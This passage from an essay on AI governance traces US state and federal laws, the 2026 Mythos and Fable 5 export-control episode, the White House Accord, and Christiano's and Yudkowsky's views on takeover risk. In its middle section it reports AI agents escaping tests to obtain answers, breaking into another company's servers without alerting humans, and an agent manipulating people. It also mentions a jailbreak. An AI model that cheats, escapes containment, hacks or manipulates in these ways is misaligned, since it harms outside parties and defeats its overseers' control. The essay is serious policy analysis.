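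Congress then considered blocking state AI laws as well. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Many of the senators who objected were concerned about child safety, musicians' rights or their states' powers, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on superintelligence. It left states free to pass AI laws but added no restrictions on developers.

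### California and New York

California used that freedom in September, exactly a year after the veto, when Newsom signed Senate Bill 53. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" explicitly includes the risk that a model will evade its developer's control and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage.

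The new law is binding and addresses loss of control more directly than the vetoed bill did, but it requires much less of companies. They don't have to build a shutdown mechanism or hire an auditor, and the state can't block a release. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. Under the European law, a company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million.

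New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June. That version barred developers that had spent more than $100 million on training from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which would have to publish and follow safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new state office would oversee the companies from 2027.

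Christiano's forecast about company policies did well here. Both states required the remaining laboratories to adopt a practice that a few had adopted voluntarily. His critic was also partly right, because each company still writes the framework that the state holds it to, so a company with low standards can comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

Trump issued an executive order against such laws that same December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's took effect on January 1, 2026, under threat of a federal lawsuit.

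### The case for a treaty, and two readings of the period

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, three months before that order. The book asks for a treaty that would have governments monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips and ban any research that could lead to superintelligence. Under its proposal, anyone who doesn't accept monitoring could be limited to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that an effective treaty would make the book a success and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. No law or institute created since 2023 met that standard.

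The book's online supplement is more hopeful about treaties than Yudkowsky was in 2022. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that leaders who expect superintelligence to kill them and their children will sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted such a treaty at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, designed to preserve access to current, safe AI applications. This approach depends on persuading leaders, and *Will there be warning shots?*, also in the supplement, describes the response to AI systems caught lying or trying to escape as "a collective shrug". It repeats the argument from gain-of-function research and warns that a disaster caused by a weak AI may not lead to measures against superintelligence.

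MIRI remained pessimistic. In *The Problem*, its research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response, though that figure does not show how likely they thought such a response was. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, described the existing world as close to a "Light-Touch" scenario with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of the book, Kraus found Yudkowsky's pessimism "stable" since 2022. Kraus objected that the book sometimes assumes society will sleepwalk into superintelligence. Its takeover story is set in a world with no meaningful AI regulation, although lost jobs, scams and other visible harms could alarm the public into demanding some.

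Governments had already acted without a disaster to prompt them, which strengthens Kraus's objection. One critic, who had earlier argued the point with Yudkowsky, wrote that pessimists had been far too gloomy about governance before ChatGPT and had still not learned enough from the mistake. Someone who admitted having been too pessimistic replied that the right amount of pessimism was still unknown, because governments might yet intervene in ways that made things catastrophically worse.

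The pessimists can answer that attention to AI risk commits governments to little. A president revoked the most important American measure with one signature, a governor vetoed the strictest bill, and the laws that survived mostly require companies to produce documentation. In 2022 Christiano had argued that governments might restrict powerful computers, but by the end of 2025 none had capped the computing power a developer could use. He could point to binding laws, passed within three years of ChatGPT's release, that treat loss of control as a real risk. These laws go some way toward his position but fall far short of the success he had in mind.

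The American reversal is fairly weak evidence for Yudkowsky. He expected restraint to fail because chips and algorithms spread, but Biden's order ended because a new president disliked it. The DeepSeek models fit Yudkowsky's argument better. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American chip controls, released a model that performed about as well as the leading American models of a few months earlier. By the usual formula, its training took 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion words and word fragments, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

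## Government action and the two men's views in 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force an AI company to withdraw two frontier models, which it had never done before. Six weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from its tests and broken into another company's systems. The forced withdrawal shows how fast a government can act against a developer, and the break-in comes close to the warning shot that people had argued about in 2022.

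### The June order and the export controls

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The White House prepared an order on such models. Axios reported in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Trump first delayed signing the order because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Before he signed it, lobbyists reportedly got the government's early access to new models cut from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

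Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. One clause rules out using the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing. The order never mentions loss of control. It directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but doesn't cover AI that breaks in without being asked to.

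Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded model. The order arrived on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to make Fable 5 ignore its safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found the method, and officials feared that people would use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could already do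 what the demonstration showed, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The legal basis for the directive was foreign access, but the reported concern was misuse, and nobody claimed that the models were escaping anyone's control.

The government backed down in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to his letter as quoted by Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. The two sides negotiated these terms in private.

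In 2022 Christiano predicted that states would react forcefully to a laboratory that acquired hard power of its own. A model with the hacking skills of a national intelligence service is an early form of such power, and the US government took it off the market in one afternoon, without a new law. This is some evidence for his view of what governments can do, but weaker evidence that they will do it for the right reason. Chatham House points out that a restriction imposed just before release does not slow the development of the next model, and an AI takeover could begin with a model that its developer has never released.

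On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for permission to release it more widely. The administration finished its "voluntary" framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. He thought Congress might need to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers.

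Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statute. By the end of the summer, members of Congress had introduced two bills to create one, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Without a statute, the president can end the system he improvised as easily as he ended Biden's system.

### The summer incidents

While officials were examining Fable 5's safeguards, AI agents at OpenAI had already escaped onto the internet. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on the book's first anniversary, date the first escapes to May and the first attacks on other companies to July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the agent manipulated people instead of hacking machines. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and a METR investigation in August showed that the situation had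 been much worse than the first announcements implied.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described the central incident in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026). A model under test escaped its test environment to get the answers and broke into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of agents worked together, and none tried to alert a human. OpenAI admitted in its report that models had cheated before. According to Tang, this case came to light only because it harmed an outsider.

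This incident was a warning shot by the definition used in 2022, because it did harm, everyone survived, and it showed AI systems acting against their developers' wishes without a criminal directing them. It was much easier to interpret than COVID, whose origin governments still dispute, because the companies admitted what had happened. Christiano was right that weaker systems would misbehave visibly first. That gives governments something to respond to but does not guarantee a response, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already complained that people disregard such signs.

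The agents also seem to have been cheating on a task rather than trying to take over, so an official could reasonably treat the incident as a computer security problem. Someone who already believed in AI takeover would see the same behavior as practice for it. Rob Bensinger had warned about this gap in interpretation in 2022.

### The companies call for a slower pace

The people who built the systems acted first. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international cooperation on how fast AI may improve itself. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of that above 10% within ten years. Four years earlier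 Hubinger had hoped that warning shots would have their effect mainly through the laboratories, and so far this one has had its effect mainly there.

Anthropic's chief executive went further than most of his critics expected in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. He also promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Tang welcomed these promises but argued that voluntary commitments alone would not hold and that governments had to cooperate on the pace of development.

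Amodei's essay does not refute Yudkowsky's point that one careful developer can't stop the next. Amodei runs a company in the same race, and though he asks everyone to slow down, he can set the pace only for his own company.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" in the name means AI. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

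Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, signed the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord, which is entirely voluntary, also includes safeguards against models accessing systems they were not meant to reach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same meeting, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers.

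Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Five days after the signing, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

The task force met the companies on December 3 and set deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance with the accord by the January date. The controls should "monitor the alignment of models" so that the models do not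 enter digital systems in unexpected ways.

That last phrase is the clearest sign that the summer incidents changed anything in Washington. The administration's June order dealt with human hackers, and by December the White House was asking companies to check whether their models were aligned. Oliver Habryka had predicted that people would blame an AI accident on one wicked chief executive, but the accord treats the models' behavior as a problem for the whole industry. Even Meta signed, a year after refusing to sign the European code of practice. However, the companies choose and pay the auditors, the White House announced no penalty for missing a date, and a company could meet every deadline without delaying any training runs.

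The public would probably support more government action. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll that AP-NORC published on October 8, 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Polls like this put pressure on politicians, though voters can hold such a view for years without it deciding an election.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, written in November for people who work on AI safety, Jurkovic (2026) recommended lobbying Congress or the Trump administration for a pause only if an incident about ten times as severe as the summer's warning shot happened within six months. Until then, he thought they should press the laboratories directly, or the state government of California. If he is right, the summer's incident was severe enough to produce an accord but not a pause.

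### Europe and China

The European Commission had stronger powers. Since August 2, the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

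Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over these incidents, because the law exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. If they are right, the first binding law on loss of control doesn't cover testing, where loss of control is most likely to begin. The investigations may settle this, and they would be the first real test of whether a government will penalize a developer for what its AI did on its own.

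European officials also depend on Washington for access to the models. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but American export controls blocked it within days. Chatham House complained that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. It expected little from the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July because it considered global rules a "non-starter" without the United States and its companies.

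Yudkowsky counts only a worldwide halt as a serious response, so for him relations between the United States and China matter more than anything the European Union can do. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

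Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The dialogue and the incident channel could become useful, since governments that want to stop a dangerous project abroad first need a contact there. The reported terms do not limit what either country may build.

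### Christiano in November

Christiano had left government by then and again headed the Alignment Research Center. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Forbes Australia quoted him as saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He described the short-term danger in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but was speaking as a private citizen.

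Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. At that speed, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these full-speed figures imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time, since 0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.30. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarized his message as even odds of disaster if developers go ahead at full speed.

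In Christiano's scenario, AI systems take over more and more of the AI research inside laboratories, the research speeds up, and at some point the developers can no longer control what they are producing. He thought it "pretty likely" that someone would have to slow this process down, and he worried about whether anyone could. He thought risk assessment and governance were probably too immature for anyone to notice when things started to go wrong. The laboratories' security was also too weak in his view, so if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, there was a good chance that someone would steal it or the methods behind it.

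His main proposal was that the laboratories should pause further progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and an American company that saw its models going wrong would no longer be able to stop. He also wanted an urgent effort to find out whether AI able to overthrow a government was three, six or twelve months away.

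He was only moderately hopeful about alignment. He thought better methods of grading AI behavior would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems solve the problem themselves while they are accelerating.

### Yudkowsky and Soares a year after their book

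Yudkowsky and Soares presented the summer as confirming their fears. They noted that Congressman Brad Sherman had held up their book in the Capitol in January, more attention than Yudkowsky would have predicted in 2022. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares had stopped saving for retirement and, in October, gave better than even odds that humanity has less than ten years left.

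Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, still asked governments for a worldwide halt. In its June update, *Announcing* (2026), MIRI wrote that of the policy scenarios it had studied, only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It offered its sample treaty to show that states could enact a halt. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty appeared in a conference volume in July, believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They add that AI progress could make it less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

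This pessimism differs from that in Yudkowsky's list, which rested on the spread of chips and algorithms. His institute, MIRI, now says that a treaty could work for the moment but that governments don't want one. MIRI has given little sign of becoming more hopeful that they will.

### How far the positions have moved

Christiano has changed more. In 2022 he gave about a 15% chance of a transformed world by 2030, and now he gives about a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year at full speed. A commenter warned him in 2022 that his hopes for policy depended on the transformation coming later. A warning shot came anyway, but the objection has become hard to answer, because the danger may arrive within a year and a legislature can take two years to pass a law.

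This may be why Christiano wanted the laboratories to act first when he asked for a pause in November. Companies could stop work on algorithms within a week, whereas a state would struggle even to detect such work. His pause also covers algorithmic research, the half of Yudkowsky's demand that is hardest to enforce by treaty, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. The two men still disagree about what a pause is for. Christiano wants to secure the laboratories and then proceed, with AI doing much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who follows that plan will probably kill everyone.

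Christiano and Yudkowsky have moved closer together on the danger of rivals. Christiano's fear that China would steal a system an American company was holding back is a version of Yudkowsky's point that five others soon catch up with the leader. Better security can delay theft, but Yudkowsky's 2022 account includes nothing that would slow the spread of published research.

Others in the field are having the same argument about where to put their effort. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that before 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause unlikely. They planned for the leading companies to slow down together at the last moment and use their lead time for alignment research. After ChatGPT they rightly became more hopeful about governments. Alexander still thinks a pause gives the best chance of survival, but he complains that many now treat the plan for a company slowdown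 as a betrayal and would abandon it for little or no increase in the odds of a pause.
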